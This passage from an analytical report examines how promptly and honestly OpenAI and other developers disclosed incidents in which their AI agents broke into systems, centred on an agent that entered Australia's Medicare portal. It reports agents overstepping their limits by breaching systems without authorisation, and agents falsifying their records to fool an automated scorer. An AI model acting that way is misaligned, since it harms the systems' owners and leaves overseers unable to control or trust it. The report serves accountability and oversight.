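METR's work therefore strongly corroborates what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides very little evidence of how honestly and promptly OpenAI reported, which is the subject of this comparison. The date on which OpenAI first connected its agents with the breach comes largely from OpenAI itself, although Hugging Face could presumably contradict OpenAI's account of when the two companies spoke.

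### Four weeks of silence about Medicare

The Medicare agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent did not reach any personal health records. The company found the intrusion during a review of old logs prompted by the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

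Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs when OpenAI learned of the breach and when it told Australia, using emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened in Australian time. For most of those 54 days, OpenAI was probably misinformed about its own agents, much as the Chinese government was about its CFC-11 factories. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Australia.

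OpenAI eventually reported the breach in an email sent at 2.42 am to an address where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The government also held the news for a while before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

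The email disclosed the main facts, including that an OpenAI model had read internal files on the server, and offered evidence and a briefing. But a company that wanted a government's urgent attention could have telephoned a senior official.

OpenAI apologised publicly by 29 September and promised to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

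The explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI was searching an enormous quantity of logs, and mistakenly accusing its own agent would have wasted the agency's time. But Hugging Face had published a partial notice three days after the attack on it ended. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face the day it found the first evidence, so it already knew how to report an incident before it understood everything.

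OpenAI also published its long report on the Hugging Face attack before disclosing the Medicare breach. The report came out on 26 August, at least two weeks after OpenAI's security team had documented that breach. It attributed the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test questions and messages between agents. The Medicare agent, however, was working on an ordinary research question. The report's explanation may be accurate for the Hugging Face attack, and its drafters may not have known about the Medicare breach, but it would have misled a reader who took it as reassurance about OpenAI's agents in general. METR's investigators made their last visit on 15 and 16 August, also after OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, but their agreed questions did not cover whether similar incidents had occurred.

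In one respect, though, the Medicare disclosure is better evidence of honesty than the quick confession in July. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The victim had noticed nothing, so a purely self-interested company had more reason to keep quiet. Exposure was still possible, since OpenAI's own staff knew and the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to the company's agents.

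After OpenAI's admission, the inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and the government set up a task force and is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law. If other developers conclude that OpenAI suffered for confessing, they will be less inclined to search their own logs. However, Albanese's stated complaint was about the delay, and penalizing delay gives companies a reason to report sooner. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

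### What prompted the other disclosures

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, and Meta followed six days after that. The timing suggests that the first admission led other companies to look for similar incidents, or to disclose ones they already knew about. It may also have made disclosure easier, because the second or third company to admit a problem attracts less attention. Google's confirmation is the weakest evidence of candour among these cases, since a journalist had already reported the breach.

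OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the Hugging Face breach because of a legal duty to report it. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's narrow definition of an incident covers some deception by models, but Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence that agents had falsified parts of their records. That evidence would not necessarily have changed his answer, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. But it shows how hard it is for an official to apply the definition before anyone has investigated.

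### Incidents that never became public

All five rows of the table describe disclosed incidents, so they can't show how often companies conceal incidents. The public cases are also a small part of what the companies know. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and most of those incidents have not become widely known. METR had separately documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, though not all of these were break-ins.

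How many incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and its review goes back to November 2025. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had "not found any cases" involving Australian government websites. That is much less reassuring if Anthropic searched less thoroughly than OpenAI. A small developer that can't afford a search like OpenAI's could truthfully give the same answer.

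Official statistics will not provide the missing information soon. California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and it does not have to include events below the law's threshold.

OpenAI has not published how many of the organisations it notified had already noticed the intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face had and Services Australia had not. That figure would give outsiders some idea of how many intrusions other developers may not have reported, and OpenAI could publish it without naming any victims. If, for example, five out of 100 had noticed, a developer that had heard from one victim but never searched its logs might expect to find around 19 more. The estimate would be rough, because OpenAI's own search may have missed some intrusions and other developers' victims may be more or less watchful.
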